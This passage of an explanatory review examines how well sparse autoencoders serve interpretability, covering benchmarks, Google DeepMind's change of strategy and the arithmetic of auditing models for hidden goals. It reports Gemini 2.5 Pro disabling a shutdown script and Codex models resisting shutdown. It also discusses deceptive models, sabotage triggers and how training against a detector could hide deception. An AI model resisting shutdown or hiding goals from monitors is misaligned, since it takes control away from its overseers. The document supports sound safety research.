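| Squared reconstruction error | 14.2 |
| Effect on next-token loss | 8.4 |
| sae-probes (113 tasks) | 5.4–6.6 |
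| Sparse probing | 1.8–4.2 |
| RAVEL, sparing other facts | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretation | 1.8 |

Squared error is easy to measure with precision because it averages over a vast number of activations, and it is also what training minimises. That precision doesn't necessarily make it relevant to real tasks. But the table shows that a researcher could easily detect an improvement in reconstruction and miss the accompanying improvement in usefulness.

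The results also depend on how much the SAEs differ. The four SAEs in the table differed greatly in design and number of active latents, and the benchmarks mostly ranked them similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For the four similar Matryoshka SAEs, the average was 0.08. If the benchmarks rank similar SAEs differently, those rankings can't all match the ranking by reconstruction error, whatever the true relationship between reconstruction and performance.

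There is some evidence that better reconstruction goes with better performance. As the four SAEs trained, their reconstruction improved, and so did their scores on the two probing tests, automated interpretation, and the RAVEL measure in the table. A practitioner comparing a half-trained SAE with a finished one would therefore be right to prefer the one with lower error. But many other things change during training, so this does not show that lower error caused the better scores.

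Noise is a weaker explanation for the null result that Kantamneni and colleagues found, because their 113 tasks became the most reliable test in the audit. One comparison used Chanin's four Matryoshka SAEs, which differed in how many partial dictionaries they trained at each step. In all three sets of training runs, the version with one had the lowest squared error, while the version with two scored highest on the 113 tasks when probes used five latents. The differences were small, but random variation between runs is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

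### What artificial data show

When researchers generate the activations themselves, they know the true features and can score an SAE against them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark uses two scores. For the first, they pair each latent with a different true feature and average how closely the directions match. The second is the F1 score of each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature.

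Chanin used these scores to evaluate the tests on 35 SAEs of five designs. Probing performed fairly well. For single features that the SAE had room to learn, the rank correlation between probing accuracy and the match in directions ranged from 0.49 to 0.76, depending on the number of latents. But with 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 99%, although the average similarity between their directions and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so probing could barely distinguish between good SAEs. TPP at its standard setting did not correlate with the match in directions. SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

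Reconstruction was also a poor guide to feature recovery when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared SAE designs. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but did badly on both scores. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both at most settings despite explaining relatively little variance. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes trained with labels. The pattern persisted when the researchers varied how strongly the features were correlated, how often they occurred and how deeply they were nested. SAEBench results show the same pattern, but neither noise nor a faulty test can explain it here.

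Dictionary size helps explain why an SAE with lower reconstruction error isn't always better. The benchmark's SAEs have too few latents to cover every feature, which is probably true of SAEs for real models too. Such an SAE can reduce its error by blending features that occur together.

Suppose one latent has to cover two features, "animal" in the direction (1, 0) and "dog" in the direction (0, 1). "Dog" appears in half of the activations that contain "animal" and never without it, so the activations are (1, 0) and (1, 1) equally often. If the latent points along (1, 0), it reconstructs the first activation perfectly and leaves a squared error of 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. If it points along (0.89, 0.45), it leaves a squared error of 0.2 on both. The blended latent reconstructs better, but it doesn't match either feature. A developer who used the blended latent to steer a model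 towards animals in general would also steer the model towards dogs.

Matching Pursuit SAEs can also lower their error by repeatedly searching the remainder and fitting accidental overlaps between directions as if they were real structure. The researchers varied how much the features overlapped by changing the number of dimensions while keeping the same features. With more overlap, the other designs explained less of the variance, as expected when activations become harder to separate. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of it, even though their latents matched the true features less well.

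Allowing more latents to be active generally improves reconstruction but can lower the quality of the latents. In the artificial data, it made latents less likely to miss their features but more likely to be active when those features were absent. In four of the five designs, F1 fell steadily as the number of active latents rose from 15 to 45, even though the true number of active features averaged 34. The match in directions stayed level or rose slightly, so the best setting depended on which measure of quality was used.

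How an SAE lowers its error therefore matters more than by how much. A more flexible encoder can lower error by fitting overlaps. A larger dictionary reduces the pressure to blend features, so it could in principle both reduce error and improve quality, but dictionary width made almost no difference to Kantamneni and colleagues' probes on a real model.

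## Why did Google DeepMind's team cut back its SAE research?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its SAE research in March 2025 because SAEs repeatedly performed worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. In December 2025 the team also said it had been wrong to use reconstruction to measure its progress in 2024. Later that month it released a larger collection of SAEs than before, so it had not abandoned them.

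### What the team decided

SAEs had recently been the main focus of Google DeepMind's team. In a 2024 progress update, the team listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

In March 2025, alongside their harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research on understanding and improving SAEs rather than using them. They doubted that SAEs or related methods would transform interpretability soon, if ever, and speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. But they said they did not think SAEs were useless or want everyone to stop working on them, and the team would keep SAEs as one of its tools.

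The team said it might return to SAE research if someone made significant progress on the core flaws, or if it found an especially important and tractable direction. In the meantime, it planned to compare different versions of a model, study models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

### Why one failure was not enough

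Smith and colleagues described two hopes for SAEs. The more ambitious was that latents would match a true set of concepts inside the model. They thought current SAEs were far from this, and they were unsure whether such a set exists. The more modest hope was that an imperfect description would still help with important problems, such as detecting whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

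The team reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with hard problems, they should already make something possible that simpler methods cannot do. To test this, the researchers looked for a task that had an objective score, that people outside interpretability cared about, and on which they expected SAEs to do better than other methods. They chose detecting harmful intent, and linear probes outperformed SAEs.

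The team found this disheartening but not enough reason to change direction. They were persuaded by similar failures that other groups had meanwhile reported: Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Farrell and colleagues on unlearning, and Wu and colleagues on steering. The few successes against proper baselines mostly involved niche settings or simple concepts, such as whether a piece of text is a regular expression (a pattern for searching text). If SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find a convincing use for them.

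A rough calculation shows how much repeated failures matter. Suppose SAEs are either a large advance, with a 50% chance of beating the baselines on any given task, or a modest one, with a 10% chance. If the two seem equally likely at first, the estimated chance of a large advance falls to 36% after one failure and 9% after four.

The calculation assumes that the tasks were suitable and the failures were independent, but both assumptions are doubtful. If even a large advance would succeed on only 20% of tasks like these, four failures still leave a 38% probability that SAEs are such an advance. All four projects also started from a concept the researchers could already name, so they may have failed for the same reason. The results are therefore strong evidence that SAEs are a poor way to detect or control known concepts, but weaker evidence that they are a poor way to search for unknown ones.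 Smith and colleagues made a similar distinction and remained excited about using SAEs to investigate mysterious failures in models.

### What they asked of future SAE research

The team still considered SAE research worthwhile, but wanted much less effort to go into improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They suggested taking a known flaw, finding its cause, changing the method and checking that the flaw had shrunk. They praised Matryoshka SAEs for reducing *feature absorption*, in which a latent for a general concept doesn't activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. They also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with much less compute, even if some accuracy is lost.

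They gave an example of their own. Some latents are active on more than 10% of tokens and often seem uninterpretable. Ordinary sparsity penalties do little to prevent this because they depend only on L0, which is the sum of the latents' frequencies. The team added a term that grows with the square of each frequency:

penalty ∝ Σ f_i (1 + f_i / f₀)

Here f_i is the share of tokens on which latent i is active, and f₀ sets the frequency at which the extra term starts to dominate. Two latents with frequencies of 1% and 39% contribute as much to L0 as two at 20%. But with f₀ at 10%, the uneven pair has a penalty of 1.92 and the even pair 1.20, so the penalty discourages very frequent latents.

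The change removed most of these latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. When the team gave frequent latents more weight in the average, interpretability stayed level or improved. They were not sure this was real progress, because the SAE might have split each uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones. Some frequent latents may also represent something real that nobody has understood yet.

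### The December 2025 restatement

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended the argument from SAEs to the whole field. In it, the team gave up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now wanted to work directly on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and to judge methods by their results.

In the proposal, a *North Star* is an intermediate goal that would bring researchers meaningfully closer to safe AGI. A *proxy task* is an objective task, possible on today's models, that measures progress towards that goal. For example, developers want to know how future models will behave when nobody is testing them, so a suitable North Star is to stop models from behaving differently during tests. The proxy task is to try to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it.

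To check a proxy task, researchers should ask whether success on it would make them more confident of reaching the North Star. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could score perfectly on a benchmark but still miss strategic deception.

#### The case against reconstruction as a measure

The team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by tracking reconstruction and sparsity instead of proxy tasks. It had found SAE designs with lower error and shown that SAEs still worked on frontier models, but six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether SAEs could lead to an interpretable description of any activation. Nanda (2025) similarly said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, that in the first half of 2024 the team had a number it could improve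 but no idea whether improving it helped.

A perfect reconstruction would be valuable, but the team considered it highly unrealistic. It did not know what level of error would be good enough, or how to predict from the error what an SAE could do. If a new design reduces FVU from 20% to 15%, for example, an auditor cannot tell from either figure whether the SAE will expose a hidden goal. The team rejected reducing the error as a proxy task because it saw no clear "North Star" goal to which the task corresponded. Surfacing evidence that a model is scheming would be a North Star, and auditing games would be proxy tasks for it. The team remained excited about SAE research of that kind.

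Anthropic researchers had already seen part of the problem in 2024. They warned in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the company publishes its interpretability work, that an SAE's training loss was an imperfect guide to its usefulness, and that the relationship between the two might not hold at large scale.

The team had learned more from proxy tasks because its predictions could fail, as its prediction about sparse probes had. It would also have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept such as being tested, but on Claude Sonnet 4.5 an ordinary steering vector did at least as well. The team acknowledged that Nguyen and colleagues' SAE classifiers for personal information were a counterexample, but noted that even these were outperformed when the data were only in English. Nanda concluded overall that SAEs were "pretty great" for suggesting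 unexpected hypotheses but did worse than simple methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

Chanin found that SAE benchmarks are noisy, so a team that judges SAEs by proxy tasks instead of reconstruction may need larger experiments to tell whether a small change helped.

#### Trying the simple method first

The team also recommended *method minimalism*, which means trying prompts, probes and steering before anything more complicated. Its example was an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had to solve maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt to protect itself.

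The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation without using an SAE. Confusion may not explain resistance in other models, since Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

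### Were the tasks badly chosen?

Sam Marks of Anthropic, first author of the paper on the hidden-objective auditing game, objected to the March decision in an exchange on X. He argued that the probing experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even a perfect SAE, he said, might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than linear ones. He was also disappointed that the field had chosen many applications where interpretability had no realistic advantage.

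Smith and colleagues had partly conceded the point, writing that they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat linear probes on unfamiliar data. But Nanda replied that safety researchers need to detect harmful intent, so failure on it counts against SAEs whatever the cause. A small gap would not have worried him, but this one was large enough to suggest that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. He added that he had changed his mind because several applications had failed and because SAEs themselves had flaws, including missing features and latents that often did not respond to text matching their descriptions. He agreed that the tasks could have been much better and asked for suggestions.

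Marks also argued that poor reconstruction is a problem with SAEs specifically, but that when a simple method that does not use interpretability solves the same problem, the result is mainly evidence that the problem never needed interpretability. He counted most linear probes among such methods, since a developer who uses a probe only as a classifier learns nothing about how the model works. On this reading, the negative results should have lowered the team's opinion of interpretability in general. Arthur Conmy, a member of the team, said that his own opinion had fallen and that he had moved to other work on model internals and evaluations. He still thought SAEs had underperformed relative to the field's investment in them.

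#### Is a rough description enough?

Marks and the team agreed on more than the exchange might suggest. Marks doubted that a complete and highly accurate account of a model would be much more valuable than an approximate one. He argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague version should be useful already. He had treated SAEs as an elaborate way of clustering activations, with some connection to the model's mechanisms, so he had less reason to change his mind than people who had hoped for an exhaustive account.

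Marks disagreed with Nanda about what makes interpretability valuable. He attributed only about 35% of its expected value to discovering problems nobody had anticipated. He expected more from overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data isolate the relevant part of it. For example, a model might tell people what it believes, or what it expects them to believe. Both produce the same answers to questions that people can answer correctly, so it is hard to train a probe to distinguish them using labelled examples.

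SHIFT, a method that Marks helped develop, is an example. A classifier learns to predict people's occupations from their biographies, but gender is a misleading clue in its training data. A researcher inspects the latents the classifier relies on and removes those that seem to represent gender, without needing labelled examples that separate gender from occupation. The method requires only that the relevant latents exist and are recognisable.

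The evidence for SHIFT weakened later, when simply deleting gendered words from the biographies turned out to work about as well. Marks acknowledged that this made him less confident the method would succeed on harder problems. Another participant doubted that the underlying problem would arise in practice, because developers could put the same effort into collecting better data. Marks describes a plausible use for an incomplete SAE, but his best example does not yet show that the SAE is necessary.

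### Does the pragmatic approach give up too much?

Another objection is that important discoveries often come from curiosity, with no application in mind. One critic of the December proposal asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before working them out. On this view, requiring a result within ten years would steer researchers away from the most important discoveries.

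The team had anticipated this objection and thought it might be right. Its members disagreed about how much undirected research to do, but agreed that part of the field should do it. They argued that many people are already drawn to basic science, so an additional researcher would probably contribute more by working on a concrete safety problem. The team still left room for curiosity. It suggested exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a proxy task to check whether the findings were real. The task can be as simple as predicting how a change to the prompt will affect the model.

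That reply is more persuasive for studying a strange behaviour than for developing a new kind of dictionary, which may take many months to show any benefit. The team allowed more time for research with slower feedback, but it gave no rule for telling a method that needs more time from one that will never work. In March 2025, SAEs could have been either. Smith and colleagues had said it was hard to distinguish a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

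The team agreed that the charge of giving up was true in a strict sense, since it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. But it denied giving up on safety, because it thought making AGI go well did not require a near-complete account of how models work. It thought reverse-engineering should remain one bet among several, judged like the others by its results on tasks.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later critique, disputes that last condition. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources. The critique argues that comparing them with less demanding methods that do not look inside the model favors whatever scores well, even if it adds no understanding. It recommends that researchers commit either to understanding models or to improving scores. The danger is real, but the team's definition of a proxy task reduces it. Finding a hidden goal in an auditing game and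 predicting which prompt edit will stop a model from deceiving people are both scored tasks that also test understanding.

### What the laboratories did next

Google DeepMind's largest SAE project after the March decision was Gemma Scope 2, announced on 19 December (Google DeepMind, 2025). The collection covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes *transcoders*, which imitate the computation of part of a layer instead of reconstructing a single activation. The company described it as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to produce it.

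This large release is consistent with what the team had said, though it may look like a reversal. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Gemma Scope 2* that they were interested in tracing computations and debugging strange behaviour, and less excited about research into new SAE designs. They mostly kept the training method of the first Gemma Scope and changed it where the team had found specific flaws. They fine-tuned the SAEs for chat models on the models' own replies, used Matryoshka training, and added a penalty that eliminated latents active on more than 10% of tokens. Matryoshka training and the penalty can both make reconstruction worse.

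McDougall and colleagues still reported FVU and the loss gap, noting that researchers have no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. They also fine-tuned a few SAEs to preserve the model's predictions, as Karvonen had proposed. The questions they hoped others would answer included how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

Anthropic kept a more ambitious goal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the aim of interpretability to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track. The company's daily practice is closer to Google DeepMind's than this goal suggests. According to the December proposal, Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the steering work on Sonnet 4.5, also uses objective tasks to validate findings, but he finds them of little help during the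 research itself, when he prefers to try many methods until he understands the behaviour. In 2026, Anthropic kept using SAEs in its safety assessments of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and introduced natural-language autoencoders.

OpenAI's 2025 studies of monitoring and emergent misalignment used SAEs as tools without trying to improve their reconstruction. Opinions at OpenAI differed, and one member of its interpretability team published a personal argument for continuing ambitious mechanistic interpretability.

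Goodfire objected to the March decision. Its researcher Tom McGrath told Nanda that he preferred the term "interpreter models" because his company cared about the goal, not any particular method. He was still excited because he thought unsupervised learning was the only way to learn something new about a model. Nanda agreed that finding unknown concepts was still promising, but called this a weaker claim than the original hope of a crisp and complete decomposition. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* adds a reason to continue that has little to do with monitoring or auditing. Scientific models such as Evo 2, which the Arc Institute trained on genomes, may contain concepts that biologists do not yet have, and interpretability could extract them.

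## Which safety claims would need a near-complete decomposition?

A developer who claims that a model contains nothing dangerous, such as a hidden goal, needs a near-complete decomposition or some other reason to think that the search missed nothing. An auditor can show that a model does have a hidden goal with one finding that survives testing, even if most of the model remains unexplained.

### Showing that something exists

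In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on a misspelled variable name in Python code. It also responded to similar mistakes in two other programming languages, to division by zero and to invalid inputs, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When they clamped the latent to a high value, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value, the model predicted what code with a real bug would have printed without the bug.

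These tests are good evidence that the model represents errors in code, and they would be just as convincing if the SAE had missed half of the model's other features. But they don't show that the model represents no error when the latent is inactive. The researchers had not established that the latent covered every kind of error, and they suspected that many other latents also helped represent errors.

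A latent's label alone is weak evidence even that a feature for the labelled concept exists. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming latents after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". The latent known for the Golden Gate Bridge is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. An auditor who tested a latent labelled "deception" could likewise find that it responds mostly to spy novels.

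*Specificity* is how consistently a latent's activations fit its label, and *sensitivity* is how reliably the latent responds to text that matches the label. Anthropic's team could measure specificity by having a language model grade about 1,000 activations of a latent. They had more trouble measuring sensitivity, because it is hard to produce an unbiased sample of text about a concept. An auditor relies mainly on specificity to report a hidden goal, but on sensitivity to report that there is none.

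### What a clean search is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and has a search that finds such a goal 60% of the time when there is one. Out of 1,000 models like this, 100 have the goal. The search finds it in 60 of them and misses it in 40. A model that passes is therefore one of 940, of which 40 have the goal, so the chance that it has one is about 4%. For a prior probability p and a detection rate s:

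chance of a goal after a clean search = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 13% | 8.8% |
| 42% | 6.1% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.11% |

(The rates of 13% and 42% are those of Anthropic's auditing agents, working alone and in parallel.)

The search in the example more than halves the risk, which is useful. But few people would consider a model safe to put in charge of a power grid if it still had a 4% chance of having a dangerous goal.

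A positive result is easier to strengthen than a clean one because it gives the auditor a suspected goal to test. Suppose the search also raises false alarms on 5% of harmless models. It then flags 60 models with the goal and 45 without, so a flagged model has a 57% chance of having the goal. If a follow-up test confirms 80% of real goals and 2% of false alarms, that chance rises to 98% for a confirmed model.

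Searching again has limited benefit. The detection rate is the product of three probabilities: that the dictionary has a usable latent, that the auditor's prompts activate it, and that the auditor recognises what it means. If these are 80%, 90% and 83%, the product is about 60%. More prompts and more careful reading can raise the last two, but the rate cannot exceed 80% with this dictionary, and even at 80%, a search that finds nothing leaves a 2.2% chance of a goal. A second SAE helps only if it has different gaps. Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly reconstruct the same text poorly as smaller ones do, so two SAEs probably have many gaps in common.

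### Why FVU does not supply the detection rate

It is tempting to read the 60% off the reconstruction score, as if an SAE that explains 60% of the variance had found 60% of the concepts. But common concepts account for most of the variance. Imagine a model with a million concepts that don't overlap and are equally strong when present. Let each concept's frequency be inversely proportional to its rank, so that the tenth most common appears a tenth as often as the first. Now suppose an SAE learns the most common concepts perfectly and none of the others:

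| Concepts the SAE has learned | FVU |
|---|---|
| Most common 1% | 32% |
| Most common 10% | 16% |
| Most common 50% | 4.8% |

An FVU of 16% would be a good score for a large model, but this SAE has no latents for 90% of the concepts. If the hidden goal were equally likely to involve any concept, the SAE would have the right latent 10% of the time. Conversely, an SAE that has a latent for every concept but underestimates how strongly each one is active could have a poor FVU and still reveal the goal.

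The FVU also doesn't measure whether the auditor's prompts would activate the latent or whether the auditor would understand it. To estimate the overall detection rate, researchers have to plant goals in models and count how many an auditor finds, as AuditBench does. Small tests give imprecise estimates. If an auditor finds 18 of 30 planted goals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%, and the risk remaining after a search that finds nothing could be anywhere from 6.1% down to 2.7%. To be 95% confident that the detection rate is above 99%, the auditor would have to find about 300 planted goals in a row.

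The planted goals also have to resemble real ones. In an interview with Nanda in July 2025, the podcast host Robert Wiblin pointed out that researchers learn to recognise deception by studying existing models, but the most worrying model is always the newest. If that model deceives differently, a detection rate measured on older models will be too high for it.

### The case for completeness

With a complete list of features, an auditor would not need to guess what a real goal looks like. Cunningham and colleagues have described hoping for such a list, and so has Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. If every feature were on the list with a correct label, an auditor could check each entry and rule out all dangerous features, including kinds that nobody had thought to plant in a test, which no other approach to auditing allows.

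A list of harmless features does not guarantee harmless behaviour. A model could deceive someone by combining separate features for what is true, what the person believes and what answer will earn approval. None of these would look alarming by itself, and an honest teacher would need all three. To prove that a harmful behaviour is absent, an auditor would therefore need both a near-complete list of features and an understanding of how the model combines them.

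#### Rare concepts go missing first

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, Olah wrote about the possibility of "dark matter", features that a model has but researchers' methods fail to extract. Anthropic had already seen signs of such gaps in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all 32 London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in an SAE with 34 million latents.

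Sparse autoencoders capture rare concepts worst, including the signals a monitor needs, because training averages the error over mostly ordinary text. A secret phrase that triggers sabotage might appear on one token in a billion. Its latent would have to reduce the error a thousand times as much per appearance to lower the average as much as a latent for a concept found on one token in a million.

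A partial dictionary can be enough for an auditor who wants to find something. Researchers can train an SAE on the subject they care about, as Anthropic did with biology text for its bioweapons classifiers, and a few documents about London would probably fill in the missing boroughs. A hidden goal may also affect many concepts, and the dictionary needs only one of them to give the auditor a lead. With 60% of the boroughs, an auditor could easily discover that a model has an unusual interest in London, but could not show that the model has no special interest in any one borough. To fix this with more training data, the auditor would need to know which subjects were missing.

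#### Ordinary text may need only a small part of a strong model

Some interpretability researchers suspect that most of a strong model's circuits (groups of features that work together on a computation) contribute little to ordinary predictions. Destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits would probably change its output a great deal, but GPT-4 might still get most common predictions right with the remaining 5%. Nobody has tested this, but it is arithmetically plausible. If the missing circuits matter on only 5% of tokens and losing them raises the loss on those tokens by 1, the average loss gap is 0.05. Converting the gap to training compute makes it easier to compare between models but does not identify the missing circuits.

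One response is to measure fidelity on tasks that exercise the rarer circuits. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) did something similar with three common-sense tests. Replacing one layer's activations in Gemma-2B with SAE reconstructions lowered the model's accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points. GPT-2 Small lost at most one point, but it was already close to chance on one of the tests, so it had less accuracy to lose.

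Testing specific tasks works well for behaviour that someone has already seen. If a model still plants a security flaw when it runs on the reconstructed activations, the latents must contain enough of the cause to produce it. An auditor looking for unknown behaviour can't choose the relevant task, so the objection that the reconstruction is incomplete still mostly applies to claims that a model lacks a behaviour.

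#### Errors accumulate across layers

Explaining how a model reaches a decision usually requires SAEs at many layers. Suppose the SAE at each of 32 layers preserves 95% of some signal, and the losses multiply. Only 19% of the signal would remain after the last layer, even though each SAE looks accurate by itself.

Even a single SAE's error can grow as later layers process it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced the activations at one layer of Llama-3-8B with SAE reconstructions, then compared the altered model with the original a few layers later. Errors introduced at layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two layers, while those at layer 24 or later hardly grew. The early layers also had worse reconstructions from the start, so the longer path to the output explains only part of the difference.

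### Keeping the error in view

Researchers can avoid this accumulation by keeping the error in their analysis. Anthropic's *attribution graphs* show how a model produced one output. Their nodes include active latents, and the arrows show how much each node contributed to later ones. The reconstruction error at each layer gets its own node, so the reader can see how much of the output the latents don't account for.

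The arithmetic is simple if the output depends linearly on the activation. Let w be the direction that the output reads:

w·h = w·ĥ + w·e

The four-latent SAE from the first section shows why the split depends on the output. It reconstructs the activation (3, 2, 1) with an error of (0.5, 1.1, −0.2), whose squared length is about 11% of the activation's.

| Direction the output reads | From latent 1 | From latent 2 | From the error | Total | Share from the error |
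|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 17% |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 5 | 32% |
| (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 100% |

The activation and the SAE are the same in every row, but the latents explain most of the first output and none of the last. An error node therefore shows the auditor how incomplete the explanation is for the answer under investigation, which an FVU cannot do. If latents account for nearly all of a suspicious answer, gaps elsewhere in the dictionary matter much less.

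An error node shows how much of an answer comes from the reconstruction error, but not what the error represents or which earlier features produced it. Large positive and negative contributions can also cancel inside one error node and make it look unimportant. Each graph covers only one prompt, so explaining a thousand answers well does not rule out a hidden goal that appears only on a different prompt. Error nodes let an auditor honestly make limited claims, such as that known latents account for 83% of an answer, but those claims don't prove that the model has no hidden goal.

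### Using SAEs to find unknown concepts

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known defence of incomplete dictionaries, separating acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. In probing, steering and unlearning, a person specifies the concept at the start, and SAEs have mostly done worse than simpler methods. Discovery aims to find the concept, so methods that start from a known one are poor alternatives to SAEs.

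In one example, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, kept the latents that predicted how much attention each headline received, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or sorting the headlines by topic, and human raters found them more helpful.

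In another example, which used attribution graphs, a model was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active as soon as the first line was complete, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Interventions on the model confirmed this.

Peng and colleagues explain why incomplete or unreliable latents do less harm in this kind of work. Once researchers have gotten a concept from a latent, they can label the data for it directly and stop using the latent. If the "protest" latent misses half of the headlines about protests, researchers will find the missing ones when they label the data, whereas a monitor built on the same latent would miss half of its targets.

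This check works only for concepts found using the SAE. If the dictionary has no latent for headlines about money, nobody forms the hypothesis, and later tests can't reveal the omission. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for auditing, among other uses, and one of their questions is what undesirable behaviours language models exhibit. A partial list would be a useful answer, but it would not show that the model has no other undesirable behaviours.

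### Combining methods that each miss something

Nanda defends partial methods on the grounds that no part of safety research can offer certainty. He told Wiblin that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful", as long as other safeguards cover some of what interpretability misses. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin puts the target at picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time.

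If the SAE detects a concept 90% of the time, an auditor who observes the model on ten independent occasions will almost certainly see it. But if the concept is among the 10% that the SAE never detects, more observations won't help. Wiblin made this objection himself, saying the deception could be in the 10% nobody understands, or in the last 1%.

Other methods can also reduce this risk, so a near-complete decomposition is not the only way to support a claim of absence. Suppose an auditor uses an SAE, a battery of prompts and a search of the training data, each with a 60% chance of finding a hidden goal. If their failures are independent, all three miss the goal only 6.4% of the time. If all three find nothing, a 10% prior probability of a hidden goal falls to 0.7%, which is lower than a clean result from an SAE with a 90% detection rate would bring it alone.

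The weak point is the assumption that the three methods fail independently. If the model acts on its goal only after a particular phrase, and neither the prompts nor the training data contain that phrase, all three methods may miss the goal. If 20% of dangerous goals are hidden this way, the combined detection rate cannot exceed 80%, however many similar methods the auditor adds.

How developers use a detector can also make it more likely to miss a hidden goal. If they discard every model that fails the search and train a new one from scratch, the model that finally passes still has a 4% chance of a hidden goal, as in the first example. But Nanda warned that if they train a model to stop setting off the detector, it may learn to represent deception in a way that is harder to study. The detection rate would then be below 60%, and passing the search would be weaker evidence that the model has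 no hidden goal.

Nanda also described a case where partial success can be misleading. Researchers edited a model to say that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, and it then gave train directions to Rome. But the edit seems to have drowned out the old fact instead of deleting it. When someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer Rome. Nanda thinks that unlearning has the same problem, mostly suppressing dangerous knowledge. A developer who says that a model has forgotten how to make a bioweapon is claiming that the knowledge is absent. If it is only suppressed and the developer releases the model's weights, someone else may be able to remove the suppression and recover the knowledge.

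### A certificate for faithfulness

A mathematical guarantee would be more convincing than a series of clean searches. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal propose one for SAEs, although it guarantees something much weaker than the absence of a hidden goal. They run the model on an SAE's reconstructions at one layer, allowing only latents that were active somewhere in a calibration text of 2.24 million tokens. They call this altered model a proxy, and use it to put an upper limit on the original model's average loss on new text:

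loss of the original ≤ loss of the proxy + average loss gap + Δη

The loss gap averages absolute differences, so rises and falls in loss can't cancel out. The term η is the share of new passages that need a latent outside the permitted set, and Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. One bit is the loss from choosing between two equally likely tokens. The researchers smooth the predictions so that the loss can't be infinite. A further margin allows for the limited number of test passages.

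They call the limit informative if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. The intact model's loss is 5.29 bits. The table gives results for four of the eight layers they tested.

| Layer | Proxy loss | Loss gap | Limit with unlimited test data | Same top prediction as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
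| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67% |

The certificate would be uninformative at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 even with unlimited test data, because the reconstructions are too poor. Reconstruction error counts roughly twice in the formula, once by raising the proxy's loss and again through the loss gap.

The early layers may do unusually badly because the researchers allowed 64 active latents per token, while the Llama SAEs were designed for 192. Doubling the number to 128 reduced the test data needed at layer 30 from about 5,000 passages to about 1,000. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer made much less difference.

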